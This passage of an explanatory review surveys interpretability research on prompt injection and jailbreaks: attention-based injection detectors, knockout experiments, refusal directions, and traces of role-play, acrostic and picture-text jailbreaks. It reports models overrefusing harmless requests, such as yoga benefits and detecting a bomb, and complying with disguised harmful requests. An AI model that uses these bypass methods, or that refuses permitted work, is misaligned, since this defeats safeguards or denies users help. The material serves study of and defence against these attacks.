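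The benefit was small. With random directions, average accuracy across seven models rose by 0.01 to 1.73 points. The clarity-score paper also compared selected heads with random ones in Gemma 3 12B, an open model from Google. On the easy questions, accuracy rose from 50.7% to 51.7% with the selected heads and to 51.8% with random ones. The selected heads did better only on the hard questions, by 28 correct answers out of 3,166. For models of this kind, the experiments have not yet found a small set of heads responsible for the error.

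### What a model loses when it can't read

Muting these heads also weakens the models' ability to read text, which many users need. Hufe and colleagues tested whether their repaired models could identify the word in a picture from a short list of candidates. Accuracy fell from 55.5% to 25.0% for ViT-B and from 74.8% to 54.5% for ViT-bigG. So the larger models can still read many words, which is consistent with the attacks that still succeed against them.

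Images in ImageNet-100 rarely require reading, so this loss barely affects accuracy on them. But a shop that sorts medicines by their packaging would notice it at once. Muting the reading heads would also stop the name on the box from protecting against Zhang and colleagues' disguised acne drug.

Liu and colleagues did not measure how much reading ability the model loses, but they offer a way to avoid muting heads all the time. They record how strongly each selected head usually contributes on pictures without text, and mute it only when it contributes well above that level. For the clarity score, this cut the average accuracy loss on ordinary pictures from 1.0 points to 0.2, while accuracy on Disentangling fell from 82.4% to 76.8%. This does little for someone who needs the model to read, because the heads are most likely to be muted when the picture contains writing. Hufe and colleagues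 recommend their repaired models only where the danger of misleading text outweighs the value of being able to read.

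## Tracing how injected instructions take over a language model

Disabling the attention heads that read text can protect an image model from a misleading caption, but it can't protect a language model, because all of its input is text. An assistant that summarises a web page has to read every line, including any an attacker has added. The evaluator wants to know what changes inside the model when it starts following such a line as an instruction instead of summarising it.

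### Why instructions and data mix

Before a language model answers, the application joins the developer's instructions, the user's request and any outside text, such as an email, into one sequence of tokens. Marker tokens usually show where each part begins. The model looks up a starting vector for every token in the same table, so the word "send" gets the same starting vector whether it comes from the user's request or the email. Each layer then applies the same weights to all the tokens.

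Attention doesn't keep the parts separate either. A head at the last position of the prompt spreads its attention over the whole sequence, and the shares add up to 1:

S_markers + S_instruction + S_data = 1

Suppose a head gives 0.1 of its attention to the markers, 0.6 to the instruction and 0.3 to the data. If an injected line raises the data's share to 0.7, only 0.3 is left for the other two. A standard language model has a fixed rule that stops a position from attending to later tokens, but no rule that lets a head attend to an email while preventing the email from changing the task.

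The model therefore has to learn the difference in training, and the markers help only as far as it has learned to use them. *BASIS* (Qin, Zhu and colleagues, 2026) tested six versions of the prompt for each of four tasks. With the plainest prompt, Qwen3-8B, an open model with 8 billion parameters, followed the injected instruction in 178 of 500 attacks when it had to judge whether a text was positive or negative. Putting the task instruction and the text under separate roles raised that number to 265. No attacks succeeded with the two strongest prompts, which relied on repeating the task and stating explicit safety rules. Translation remained much easier to attack even with the strongest prompt, perhaps because a translator has to reproduce whatever the text contains.

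Whether more capable models are safer can depend on the prompt. Qin and colleagues estimated the share of attacks that each model would resist, averaged over the four tasks. With the plainest prompt, the estimate fell from 42% for the smallest Qwen3 model they tested to 21% for the largest. With the strongest prompt, it rose from 52% to 84%. Models that are better at following instructions also seem to be better at following an attacker's instructions, unless the prompt makes clear which instructions to follow.

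*Efficient but Vulnerable* (Yue and Yao, 2025) found a similar pattern in batch prompting, where a service saves computation by putting several people's questions into one prompt. An instruction in one question often changed the answers to the others. More accurate models tended to be easier to attack, although Claude 3.5 Sonnet was an exception.

### Attention moving away from the instruction

Hung, Ko and colleagues (2024), in *Attention Tracker*, look for the takeover at the last token of the prompt, just before the model starts its answer. For head h in layer l, they add up the attention that this token gives to the original instruction:

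Aₗₕ(I) = Σᵢ αᵢ

The sum runs over the tokens of the instruction I, and αᵢ is the attention to token i. In an 8-billion-parameter Llama 3 model, this total fell sharply in certain heads when the data contained an injection, and the attention moved to the injected instruction. The types of attack that succeeded more often also drew more attention away from I.

Most heads don't show this effect clearly, so the researchers keep only those for which

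(μ_clean − kσ_clean) − (μ_attacked + kσ_attacked) > 0

μ is the average of A over a set of clean or attacked prompts, σ is its standard deviation and k is 4. Suppose a head averages 0.60 on clean prompts, with a standard deviation of 0.03, and 0.20 on attacked ones, with a standard deviation of 0.04. The result is (0.60 − 0.12) − (0.20 + 0.16) = 0.12, so the head stays. The researchers chose the heads with just 30 sentences written by GPT-4, each with and without a simple injected command. In Llama 3, the rule kept 0.3% of the heads, or about three of 1,024.

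For a new prompt, Attention Tracker averages A over the chosen heads and flags the prompt if this "focus score" is below a threshold. Hung and colleagues tested it on five open models with 1.5 to 9 billion parameters. Its AUC for distinguishing attacked prompts from clean ones was 0.99 or 1.00 on 2,000 queries from the Open-Prompt-Injection benchmark, and between 0.97 and 0.99 on a dataset from the software company deepset. Two classifiers that use only the text were less consistent. One scored 0.97 on the first set and 0.75 on the second, while the other scored 0.69 and 0.90. AUC doesn't measure how many ordinary requests the detector would block, because that depends on the threshold.

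The results were much worse for agents, which are models that carry out tasks by calling tools such as email or a bank's payment system. Kawasaki and Lee (2026), in *Attention-based Classification for Indirect Prompt Injection*, tested the method on the same five models. They found that the published formula differs from the code, which computes

A(I) / (A(I) + A(D))

where A(D) is the attention to the data. They followed the code and corrected an error that had misplaced the boundary between instruction and data in some models. They also developed their own version, AttnDA, which uses all the heads and gives each a weight:

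wₗₕ = (μ_attacked − μ_clean) / (v_attacked + v_clean)

Here μ and v are the mean and variance of the ratio for that head. The full formula also has a small term that keeps the weights stable. The table shows the AUC averaged over the five models. The last three test sets simulate agents or an email assistant.

| Test set | Attention Tracker, heads chosen on simple sentences | Attention Tracker, heads chosen on similar data | AttnDA, trained on similar data |
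|---|---|---|---|
| deepset | 0.97 | 0.98 | 0.92 |
| AgentDojo | 0.57 | 0.62 | 0.94 |
| InjecAgent | 0.72 | 0.95 | 0.94 |
| LLMail-Inject | 0.89 | 0.93 | 0.89 |

On AgentDojo, Attention Tracker did little better than guessing, as the focus scores of clean and attacked prompts largely overlapped. Hung and colleagues had found that longer data lowered the score only slightly, but the tool outputs in AgentDojo are far longer than the texts in deepset.

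In the smallest of the five models, 41.7% of heads gave a larger share of their attention to the user's task when an AgentDojo prompt contained an attack. Attention Tracker's selection rule rejects all of these heads, but AttnDA can use them, which may explain much of its advantage.

Kawasaki and Lee had only 51 AgentDojo samples, so these results are imprecise. The 95% interval for AttnDA's AUC of 0.94 runs from 0.84 to 1.00, and it doesn't account for the uncertainty from training on so few examples. When they trained AttnDA on any of the other data, its AUC on AgentDojo was between 0.62 and 0.65. An evaluator using this kind of measurement on an agent should therefore collect attacked and clean examples from that agent first.

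### Activations before and after outside text

Attention shares show where a head looks but not what it takes from there. Abdelnabi and colleagues instead measure how much the outside text changes the model's activations, in *Get my drift?* (2024). They run the model once on the user's task alone and once on the task followed by the outside text, and record the activations of the last token at every layer. For each layer l, they then compute

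Δₗ = hₗ(task + text) − hₗ(task)

The subtraction removes much of what the user's task contributes, leaving what changed when the model read the text. An ordinary email also changes the activations, so a large difference isn't suspicious in itself. The researchers train classifiers, such as linear probes, on differences computed from both clean and poisoned examples.

They detect "task drift", meaning that the model has moved away from the task the user gave it. Detecting drift depends less on the attacker's wording than searching for suspicious phrases does. They originally used a special prompt to reveal the model's current task, but found that the classifiers may perform well without it.

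A high score on one collection of attacks doesn't show that a probe on activations will work on unfamiliar data. Kawasaki and Lee trained a simpler probe on the last layer's activations, without subtracting anything. Its average AUC was between 0.87 and 0.99 when the training and test examples came from the same set, but fell to 0.58 when they came from different sets. This doesn't directly test the method of Abdelnabi and colleagues, because subtracting the first run might remove some of the detail that made the simpler probe fail.

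Yue and Yao's probe also used the last layer's activations, and it detected attacks on batch prompts with about 95% accuracy. At that accuracy, most alarms can still be false when attacks are rare. Suppose the probe is wrong 5% of the time on both clean and attacked batches, and 100 of 10,000 batches contain an attack. It would catch 95 attacks and flag 495 clean batches, so about five out of six alarms would be false.

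### Predicting whether an injection will succeed

A detector that flags every injection also flags the ones that the model would have ignored. Qin and colleagues wanted to block only those that would work, so that an attacker couldn't stop an assistant from answering just by planting a harmless line. Their method, BASIS, uses nearly the same ratio as Attention Tracker's code:

ρₗₕ = S_instruction / (S_instruction + S_data + ε)

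ε is a tiny number that prevents division by zero. BASIS computes ρ for every head and trains two linear probes on the results. One learns to tell attacked inputs from clean ones. The other trains only on attacked inputs and learns to tell the attacks that the model followed from those it resisted. BASIS refuses an input only if both probes give a probability above their thresholds.

The researchers tested six open models with 0.6 to 32 billion parameters. The probe that detects whether an injection is present had an AUC of 1.000 on all six. Attention Tracker matched this, even though it was close to guessing on AgentDojo, so the perfect score mostly shows that these attacks were easy to detect. A separate language model that read only the text averaged 0.985, and an evaluator could run that check without access to the model being tested.

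Predicting whether an attack would succeed was harder. The score for detecting an injection predicted success with an AUC of only 0.707, while the probe trained to predict success reached 0.953. On average, BASIS blocked 93.2% of the attacks that would have worked, but it also refused 18.4% of those the model would have resisted, a share that rose to 30.7% for translation. It refused none of the clean inputs.

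The paper also reports how many successful attacks got past the defence, as a share of all attacks. For Qwen3-8B on the prompt with separate roles, this was 3.8%, or 19 of 500 attacks. But 265 of the 500 attacks succeeded, so the defence missed 7.2% of the successful ones. An evaluator deciding how often the defence fails needs the 7.2% figure.

Qin and colleagues conclude that detecting an injection and obeying it are distinct processes inside the model. In Qwen3-8B, the first probe used only about ten heads, most of which attended less to the instruction when an injection was present. The second usually relied on 100 to 300 heads, some of which attended more to the instruction and others less. The probes' weight vectors were also nearly orthogonal, meaning that the probes relied on largely different heads.

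The right angle is weak evidence for the conclusion. Qwen3-8B has more than a thousand heads, and two lists of that length are usually close to a right angle even when filled with random numbers. The second probe also gets only inputs that contain injections, so a head that only detects an injection is of no use to it. The gap between 0.707 and 0.953 is better evidence, because it shows that the strength of the first signal is a fairly poor predictor of whether the attack will work.

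A single probe trained to pick out successful attacks from all the inputs had an AUC of 0.949, almost as high as that of the two probes together. It blocked 92.9% of dangerous attacks but also refused 18.7% of harmless ones.

To train the second probe, a tester must run the attacks and record which ones work, so the probe isn't needed to estimate the success rate of those attacks. It is more useful for later inputs, when it can give a warning before the model answers. But an attacker who knows about the probe may be able to get around it.

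### Blocking the model's view of the injection

None of these measurements shows that attention causes the takeover. A model might start to follow the injected instruction for some other reason and attend to it more as a result. Attention knockout tests whether attention is the cause by blocking attention to the injected text in chosen layers.

Chen, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *IterInject*, used it on Qwen3.5-27B, an open model with 64 layers. They studied 90 AgentDojo attacks, of which 28 had succeeded, 30 had partly succeeded and 32 had failed. The researchers added a number bⱼ to each raw attention score sⱼ before the softmax step:

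αⱼ = exp(sⱼ + bⱼ) / Σₖ exp(sₖ + bₖ)

For knockout, b is minus infinity for every injected token and 0 for the rest. Since exp(−∞) is 0, the injected tokens get no attention, and the remaining weights rise proportionally to sum to 1. If a head had given 0.2 to the injection, 0.5 to the user's task and 0.3 to everything else, the weights become 0, 0.625 and 0.375. The researchers changed only the attention from the last token, and kept the change in place while the model generated its answer.

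They chose the five layers where attention to the injection differed most between successful and failed attacks, and compared them with earlier and later layers. They counted an attack as reversed if the model no longer made the malicious tool call. The table gives exact 95% intervals calculated from the counts.

| Layers blocked | Attacks reversed | Share | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|---|
| 31, 35, 39, 43 and 47 | 9 of 28 | 32% | 16% to 52% |
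| Seven layers from 3 to 27 | 4 of 28 | 14% | 4% to 33% |
| Four layers from 51 to 63 | 3 of 28 | 11% | 2% to 28% |

The paper says the result confirms the middle layers as the place where the takeover happens. A difference of five or six attacks is too small to confirm that. The three tests used the same 28 attacks, so the proper comparison looks at the attacks that one set of layers reversed and the other didn't. The most favourable possibility is that all four attacks reversed in the early layers were also among the nine. That would leave five attacks that only the middle layers reversed and none the other way round. If the two sets of layers were in fact equally effective, all five would fall on the same side with probability

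2 × (1/2)⁵ ≈ 6%

Any smaller overlap would weaken the evidence. The comparison with the late layers is slightly stronger. With complete overlap, the difference would be six attacks to none, which has a probability of about 3%.

The early control blocked seven layers and still reversed fewer attacks than blocking five middle layers, so the number of layers blocked doesn't explain the difference. But the middle layers had more attention on the injection, so blocking them also disturbed the model more. A better control would block the same amount of attention to harmless text in the same middle layers. A reversal also doesn't require the model to complete the user's task, so an attack would count as reversed even if blocking left the model unable to call any tool.

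Chen and colleagues also varied the attention to injected tokens in steps, which gives better evidence that attention affects whether an attack succeeds. Adding b to an injected token's score multiplies its weight relative to the other tokens by eᵇ. With b = −2, a share of 0.20 falls to about 0.03, and with b = +2 it rises to about 0.65. In the middle layers, values of −1, −2, −5 and −10 reversed 1, 2, 6 and 10 of the 28 successful attacks. Values of +1, +2, +5 and +10 made 5, 7, 8 and 15 of the 32 failed attacks succeed. Random disturbance would not easily explain why more attacks fail as attention falls and more succeed as it rises. The researchers tested only the middle layers this way, so the results don't show that those layers matter more than others.

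Even at the strongest settings, attention in these layers only partly determined whether an attack worked. At −10, the heads gave the injection almost no attention, but 18 of the 28 attacks still worked. At +10, they gave it almost all their attention, but 17 of the 32 failed attacks still failed. The model may process the injection in other layers, or other tokens may pick up its content and pass it on to the last token. Chen and colleagues suggest reducing attention to untrusted text in these layers as a defence, but on these figures that would stop only about a third of the attacks.

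They also tried activation patching with 28 pairs of prompts, each containing an early and a final version of the same attack. Swapping the last token's activations between the two versions at the same five layers changed the outcome in only one or two of the 28 cases. They infer that the final versions work better by redirecting attention, not by changing what the model represents. This doesn't follow, because the patched model could still attend to the injected text again in the layers they didn't patch.

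### How far the pattern holds in other models

The knockout experiment covers one model. In *Hidden in Memory*, Pulipaka, Hlebik and colleagues (2026) looked for similar signs in six models, using a different kind of injection. In this attack, a document leads an assistant to save a false memory about its user, such as a preference for a certain brand, which can affect the assistant's advice in later conversations.

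In every model the attack worked on, successful injections received more attention than failed ones. The average share of attention was 0.0008 for successful injections and 0.0005 for failed ones in Gemma-4-26B, and 0.0014 and 0.0008 in Qwen-3.6-35B. But GPT-OSS-20B also gave the injected text noticeable attention and never saved the false memory in the examples tested. This agrees with the steering experiment, in which many attacks failed however much attention they received.

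The researchers also trained probes to distinguish documents containing an injection from clean ones. For each model, the best single-layer probe had an AUC between 0.93 and 0.99 and was usually in the middle or later layers. They take this as a sign that the model represents the attacker's aim and not just the wording of the text. But the attack reuses one template for many false memories, so a probe could score well by recognising the template. A tester could check this by trying the probe on attacks with different wording and on harmless documents that contain instructions, such as recipes.

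It would save a lot of work if a probe trained on one model also worked on another. When Pulipaka and colleagues compared models using the directions in which their activations varied most, the transferred probes were no better than guessing, with AUCs from 0.48 to 0.54. They then used a method called orthogonal Procrustes alignment, which finds the rotation or reflection R that makes

‖XR − Y‖²

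as small as possible, where X and Y are matching activations from the two models. The AUC rose to between 0.74 and 0.85 for nearly all pairs. Probes trained directly on the target model reached 0.77 to 0.88 in the same comparison. The models therefore seem to represent these injections in partly similar ways, but the tester still needs access to the activations of both.

### Marking data inside the network

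A more direct approach is to give the model the distinction that an ordinary transformer lacks. *ASIDE* (2025), short for architectural separation of instructions and data, does this by rotating the starting vectors of all data tokens by 90 degrees. It takes the numbers in a vector two at a time and replaces

(a, b) with (−b, a)

The rotation turns a pair of numbers (a, b) in a token's vector into (−b, a), which has the same length and is at right angles to the original pair because a × (−b) + b × a = 0. The word "send" in an email therefore starts with a different vector from "send" in the user's request. The rotation labels every token in the data, whereas marker tokens only show where the data begins and ends. The rotation adds no weights to the model, but the model needs further training to learn what the difference means.

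In the paper's experiments, models trained this way were better than ordinary versions at separating instructions from data and resisting injections, without losing general ability. The rotation isn't a complete barrier, because attention can still carry information from data tokens to the position where the model predicts its next word. The model has to learn not to treat that information as a command.

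The application must also label each token correctly. This is easy when a program fetches a web page, but harder when a user pastes in an email and asks the assistant to follow the instructions in it. A rule that blocked all instructions arriving as data would make the assistant fail at this task.

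## Tracing how jailbreak prompts prevent a refusal

Separating instructions from data does little against a jailbreak, because the harmful instruction comes from the user, whom the model should normally obey. To refuse, the model has to detect that the request is harmful and use that information to change how its answer begins. A manipulated prompt can interfere with either step or keep the answer going once it has started, and all of these failures can look the same in the output.

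### A direction for refusal

Arditi, Obeso and colleagues (2024), in *Refusal in Language Models Is Mediated by a Single Direction*, studied 13 open chat models with 1.8 to 72 billion parameters. They ran each model on 128 harmful and 128 harmless instructions and recorded the activations just after the user's message. The tokens there belong to the chat template, the fixed markers that show where the user's turn ends and the model's begins. Subtracting one average from the other gives a direction:

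r = μ_harmful − μ_harmless

To measure how strongly a prompt activates this direction, an evaluator projects the prompt's activation vector h onto it:

p = h · r̂

where r̂ is r scaled to length 1. Dividing p by the length of h gives the cosine, which ignores how large the activations are. Here is an invented example with two dimensions and r̂ = (0.6, 0.8):

| Prompt | Activation h | Projection p | Cosine |
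|---|---|---|---|
| How do I forge a prescription? | (5, 3) | 5.4 | 0.93 |
| How do I renew a prescription? | (2, −1) | 0.4 | 0.18 |
| The forgery request inside a jailbreak | (5, −2) | 1.4 | 0.26 |

Along this direction, the jailbreak looks much more like the harmless question than the harmful one, although it has the same first coordinate as the plain forgery request.

The researchers then tested whether the direction affects refusals. Removing it from the activations made the models refuse harmful requests far less often, and adding it made them refuse harmless requests too. For example, one model declined to list the health benefits of yoga on the grounds that yoga could be dangerous.

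They also studied how one jailbreak weakens the signal by appending an adversarial suffix, which is text that an optimiser has found to prevent refusals and that usually makes no sense to people. On 128 harmful requests to Qwen 1.8B Chat, the suffix reduced the activations' cosine similarity with the refusal direction to about the level of harmless requests, while random suffixes of the same length left it high. The eight attention heads that normally contributed most to the refusal direction shifted their attention from the request to the suffix. This resembles the shift during a prompt injection, but the researchers examined only one suffix on one small model and didn't test whether moving the attention back would restore the refusal.

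### More than one direction

Later work found that a single direction is too simple a description. Wollschläger, Elstner and colleagues (2025), in *The Geometry of Refusal in Large Language Models*, used gradients to search for directions that control refusal, instead of subtracting averages. They found whole cones of them. A cone contains every combination

r = λ₁b₁ + λ₂b₂ + … + λₙbₙ

in which the b's are directions at right angles to one another and no λ is negative. With two directions, for example, the cone is everything between them. The researchers found cones with up to five dimensions in all the Gemma 2, Qwen 2.5 and Llama 3 models they tested. As they added dimensions, though, more of the directions inside the cones had only a weak effect, particularly in the smaller models.

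Directions at right angles can still depend on each other. If the evaluator removes b₁ at one layer, the strength of b₂ is unchanged at that layer, but later layers may compute b₂ partly from b₁. Wollschläger and colleagues observed this dependence, so they looked for directions whose strength stayed nearly unchanged at every layer when another was removed. They found several, and each affected refusals much more than a random direction did. Removing several together had a larger effect than removing one, which suggests that the directions influence refusal in partly different ways.

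A gradient search may find directions that would affect refusal if someone shifted the activations along them, even though no real prompt does so. To check this, the researchers optimised suffixes to suppress one of the independent directions. The suffixes did suppress it, and 36% of the attempts got past the model's refusal, so prompts can change the activations along at least that direction. An evaluator who measures only the direction that Arditi and colleagues found could miss an attack that works through another one.

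Models also refuse for different reasons. *There Is More to Refusal in Large Language Models* (2026) computed directions for 11 categories of refusal, including those made on safety grounds and those made because the model lacks an ability. The directions differed, but adding any of them produced much the same trade-off between refusing harmful requests and refusing harmless ones. The paper attributes this to a shared core of features plus others specific to each category. *A Unified Mechanistic Analysis of Knowledge- and Safety-Based Refusals* (2026) reports a similar pattern, in which the commitment to refuse is shared and the specific reason emerges sharply only in the final layers.

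### Detecting harm without refusing

Arditi and colleagues acknowledged that the direction they found might represent "harm" or "danger" rather than refusal. Their method can't easily tell these apart, because the models refused nearly all the harmful examples and answered nearly all the harmless ones.

Zhao, Huang and colleagues (2025), in *LLMs Encode Harmfulness and Refusal Separately*, used the models' mistakes to tell them apart. They collected harmful requests that a model had answered and harmless ones that it had refused, such as a question about how to "kill" the lights in a room. For each request, they computed

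s = cos(h, μ_refused harmful) − cos(h, μ_answered harmless)

at two places, the last token of the request and the last token of the chat template. A positive score means that the activation is closer to the average for harmful requests that the model refused. If the two cosines were 0.7 and 0.4, for instance, s would be 0.3.

At the end of the request, prompts that the model wrongly answered or refused mostly grouped by whether they were harmful. Harmful prompts fell on the harmful side even when the model went on to answer them. At the end of the template, the wrongly handled prompts grouped by whether the model was about to refuse, so wrongly refused harmless prompts fell on the same side as correctly refused harmful ones. Removing the template tokens after the request also made all three models refuse harmful requests less often, with Llama 3 8B's refusal rate falling from 96.0% to 58.9%.

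The researchers then computed a harm direction from the end of the request and a refusal direction from the end of the template. On Llama 3, adding either one could make the model refuse most harmless requests. To separate their effects, the researchers asked the models to answer "Certainly" if a request could cause harm and "No" if it couldn't. Adding the harm direction to a harmless request changed the answer from "No" to "Certainly", but adding the refusal direction usually didn't change it.

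This is good evidence that the directions differ, but weaker evidence that the refusal direction doesn't affect the model's judgment of harm. "No" is also a word of refusal, so the refusal direction might make "No" more likely regardless of how the model judges the request.

The table gives the share of prompts that got past each model's refusal but still scored as harmful at the end of the request, meaning the jailbreak left the harm signal in place. Persuasion attacks reword the request with persuasive arguments, and template attacks put it inside a ready-made jailbreak text.

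| Model | Adversarial suffix | Persuasion | Template |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 2 7B | 100.0% | 41.6% | 100.0% |
| Llama 3 8B | 91.0% | 65.0% | 100.0% |
| Qwen2 7B | 100.0% | 75.0% | 53.5% |

The score put between 78.5% and 100% of the wrongly refused harmless requests on the harmless side, so it doesn't just label everything harmful. Zhao and colleagues propose using it as a monitor. Adversarial suffixes almost never removed the harm signal, whereas persuasion often did. Rewording may have made some of the requests less harmful, in which case a lower score would be correct. Template attacks left the signal intact in both Llama models but in only about half of cases on Qwen2, so an evaluator can't infer from the type of jailbreak alone which step failed.

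If a disguised request gets a low harm score, the model may not have recognised it as harmful, and the evaluator can test similar disguises. If the harm score is high but the refusal score is low, the model has detected the harm, and the fault lies in how later computation uses that information. More examples of harmful requests might then not help much, because the model already distinguishes them from harmless ones.

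### Where a role-play prompt weakens the signal

Chowdhury, Chang and Li (2026), in *The Safety Relay in Roleplay Jailbreaks*, traced the signal from the request to the start of the answer. They tested prompts that ask the model to play a character in a scenario but leave the harmful request visible. For every harmful request, they wrote a harmless one with the same topic and form, so the average difference in activations between the two groups is mostly due to harm, not topic or wording.

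Let r be this difference for plain requests and δ the difference when the role-play text surrounds them. The researchers measured how much of the original difference survives:

ρ = (δ · r) / (r · r)

Suppose, again with invented numbers, that r is (4, 0) both at the request and where the answer begins. If δ is (3.6, 1) at the request, ρ is 14.4/16 = 0.9, so most of the difference along r remains. If δ is (1, 2) where the answer begins, ρ is 4/16 = 0.25. The model still separates harmful from harmless requests there, but mostly along another direction.

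In three model families, the researchers found that the difference stayed strong at the request and weakened at the template tokens that introduce the answer. It was also weaker when role-play had prevented a refusal than when the model still refused. When the researchers reversed selected changes that the role-play text had caused at the template tokens, the models began refusing again, which shows that activations there influence the outcome. The measure ρ uses averages over groups of requests, so it can't explain why one particular prompt worked.

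Chowdhury and colleagues also divided each role-play text into a persona, a scenario and a set of closing instructions, and tested all eight combinations. A part that had little effect alone could have a large effect when combined with the others. An evaluator who tests each part separately and finds no effect therefore can't conclude that the whole prompt is safe.

*HARC* (2026) compared three other well-known jailbreaks and found that they affect the model's harm and refusal signals differently. DAN, a role-play attack, suppressed the refusal signal and left the harm signal intact. CodeAttack, which presents the request as a programming task, suppressed both. PAIR, in which a second language model keeps rewriting the request, reversed the harm signal but activated the refusal signal. The PAIR result doesn't fit the paper's summary, that jailbreaks succeed by suppressing these signals before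 the model can refuse. Once the model was answering, both signals recovered strongly under DAN and PAIR but only moderately under CodeAttack. At some layers, all the directions had merged into one, so an evaluator who looked only at those layers would conclude that harm and refusal were the same thing.

### Explaining a single jailbreak

Kumar and Ahuja (2026), in *Minimal, Local, Causal Explanations for Jailbreak Success in Large Language Models*, look for the smallest set of internal changes that would have made the model refuse a particular jailbreak. Their method, LOCA, compares the jailbreak with the original request, which the model refuses. For each token and each feature of a sparse autoencoder, it estimates

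effect ≈ (∇D · v) × ((h_original − h_jailbreak) · v)

where v is the feature's direction and D measures how far the model's probabilities for the first word of its answer are from those for the original request. If D falls by 0.5 for each unit along v, and the jailbreak is 2 units short of the original, restoring the feature should lower D by about 1. LOCA restores the feature with the largest expected benefit, runs the model again and repeats the calculation. Recalculating matters because one change can alter the effect of the next.

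The researchers tested LOCA on 50 jailbreaks with Gemma, Llama and Qwen models. It needed about six changes on average to restore a refusal in the Llama model, while earlier methods often failed after 20. The most important changes were to the tokens of the user's request in the earlier layers, and almost entirely to punctuation and the chat template in the later layers. This fits the other evidence that information about harm moves from the request to the template before the answer starts.

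Six changes are few enough for a person to inspect, but the explanation depends on the names people have given the features. LOCA also scores only the first word of the answer, so it is less suited to jailbreaks where the model starts to comply and then refuses.

### Why a model starts to answer and then stops

Anthropic's interpretability team traced a jailbreak on its Claude 3.5 Haiku model in 2025. The prompt hid the word "bomb" in the first letters of other words, then asked the model to put the letters together and explain how to make one. The model wrote the word and began to explain, then stopped and refused.

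The team used a method from *Circuit Tracing*, which builds a more readable replacement model by substituting a cross-layer transcoder for the MLPs. Researchers then draw an attribution graph, a diagram of which features contributed to one chosen word of the output. When a user asked Haiku directly how to make a bomb, features for "bomb" and "make" activated features for making a bomb. Those activated more general features for harmful requests, which led to the "I" that opens a refusal.

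In the jailbreak, the model worked out the hidden letters separately. Each result made part of the word "BOMB" more likely in the output, but no feature for the whole word became active beforehand. The model therefore had no internal representation of a bomb to connect with "make" until it had written the word.

Even then the model didn't refuse. Two features related to harmful requests or refusals were active on the word, but at only about 30% and 10% of their strength for the direct request. The researchers suspected that the model had not yet combined the word with the instruction to make a bomb. When they activated a "make a bomb" feature at that point, the model could refuse immediately, whereas activating features for bombs in general never made a refusal the most likely outcome. However, they had to set the "make a bomb" feature to ten times the strength it later reached naturally,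 so the test is better evidence that this route can produce a refusal than of how the model normally behaves.

After writing the word, the model began its answer by restating the request. The features for making a bomb then rose to about 80% of their strength for the direct request. But by then the model was in the middle of a sentence and was more likely to continue it than break off. It began to refuse at the start of the next sentence, with "However". In the graph, features that mark a new sentence combined with the harmful-request features to produce that word.

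Switching off the new-sentence features had a less consistent effect. The model mostly refused directly, without "However", when the researchers kept the attention weights fixed, but it went on answering when they let the weights change. The new-sentence features apparently matter partly because they redirect attention, which these graphs don't show.

Chen and Lindsey (2025), in *Circuits Updates*, describe a failed version of the same attack, in which the user spelled out "bomb" letter by letter. Haiku refused, and they expected its reason to be the same as when it refused the direct request. But the graph showed features for "bomb" leading directly to those for harmful requests, with hardly any contribution from "make". This suggested that the verb made no difference, so they replaced "make" with "detect". The model refused this harmless question too, wrongly implying that the user wanted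 to create a bomb. When the prompt instead hid "bomb" in the first letters of other words, the model fully answered the question about detecting one.

Further tests of the outputs confirmed that spelling out the word made the model more likely to refuse than asking normally did. Output tests alone could have shown this, but Chen and Lindsey had no reason to try "detect" until they saw the graph. The graph didn't explain the refusal, because tracing the harmful-request features back led mostly to error nodes, which stand for whatever the replacement model fails to reproduce. Chen and Lindsey suggest that the spelled-out word resembles jailbreaks from the model's training, but they found no direct evidence for this.

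Some feature labels were also misleading. One feature seemed to be specifically about making bombs because its example texts came from too narrow a dataset, but it responded just as strongly to usernames containing "bomb" and to a bomb emoji.

### Models that reason before answering

Reasoning models write out a chain of thought before the answer, which gives a jailbreak more places to interfere. In *Beyond a Single Direction*, Yang, Meier and colleagues (2026) tested how far refusal depends on this text in an 8-billion-parameter DeepSeek model. Changing the activations reversed 39% of refusals when the researchers kept the original chain of thought and 70% when they removed it, so the written reasoning helped keep the refusal stable. But when the model wrote new reasoning under the changed activations, the intervention reversed nearly all refusals. About half of that effect remained when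 the researchers kept the new text and restored the normal activations. An evaluator who examines only the activations at the start of the answer would miss the effect of the reasoning text.

*Refusal Falls off a Cliff* (2025) used a probe trained to predict refusals to track the refusal signal through a model's reasoning. In reasoning models that did badly on safety tests, the probe's refusal score dropped sharply over the last few tokens before the answer. Models that did well, including Phi and the reasoning version of Qwen3, showed little or no drop, and their scores sometimes rose. The drop occurs at the template tokens that end the reasoning, near where Chowdhury and colleagues saw the harm signal weaken in role-play attacks. A model's reasoning may therefore point towards refusal shortly before the model complies.

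### Harmful requests in pictures

A user can also put the harmful request in a picture. The FigStep attack, for example, turns it into an image of text. In *Seeing the Threat*, Ren, Dras and Naseem (2025) asked whether such requests get past safety training because the model doesn't process their meaning.

They started with LLaVA 1.5, which could not correctly report the words in these pictures. A vision-language model converts each patch of an image into a vector in the same space as its word vectors. For each patch, the researchers looked up the word w whose vector was closest:

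w* = argmax cos(patch, E_w)

where E_w is the vector for word w. Laid out on a grid of 24 by 24 patches, the closest words for one picture included "method", "illegal" and "organ". Ren and colleagues conclude that LLaVA picks up the general meaning without reading the text. LLaVA sees pictures through a CLIP encoder, however, and CLIP can read, so the encoder may well have passed on the words themselves. In either case, information about the harmful subject had reached the language model.

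They also found related words in Llama 3.2 Vision, but only after another language model summarised a long list of loose matches, so this result is less convincing. Qwen 2.5 VL and InternVL 2.5 read the pictures accurately. The table shows how the four models responded to FigStep. Refusals that still gave some information are counted as refusals.

| Model | Refused | Neither refused nor did the task | Complied |
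|---|---|---|---|
| InternVL 2.5 | 76% | 2% | 22% |
| LLaVA 1.5 | 50% | 2% | 48% |
| Qwen 2.5 VL | 40% | 0% | 60% |
| Llama 3.2 Vision | 12% | 84% | 4% |

Many studies count every answer that isn't a refusal as a successful attack. By that measure, FigStep would have succeeded against Llama 88% of the time, although Llama complied in only 4% of cases. Most of its other answers were irrelevant, often because it treated the picture as a request to identify someone.

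Ren and colleagues suggest that being able to read makes a model more resistant to attacks like FigStep. But Qwen reads well and complied with FigStep's requests more often than any of the other models, so poor reading can't explain why it complied. In another of their tests, which used harmful requests from AdvBench and adversarial noise in the picture, Qwen complied only 2% of the time. The difference isn't due to the picture alone, because the two tests use different requests, and FigStep's include professional advice that a model might reasonably give.

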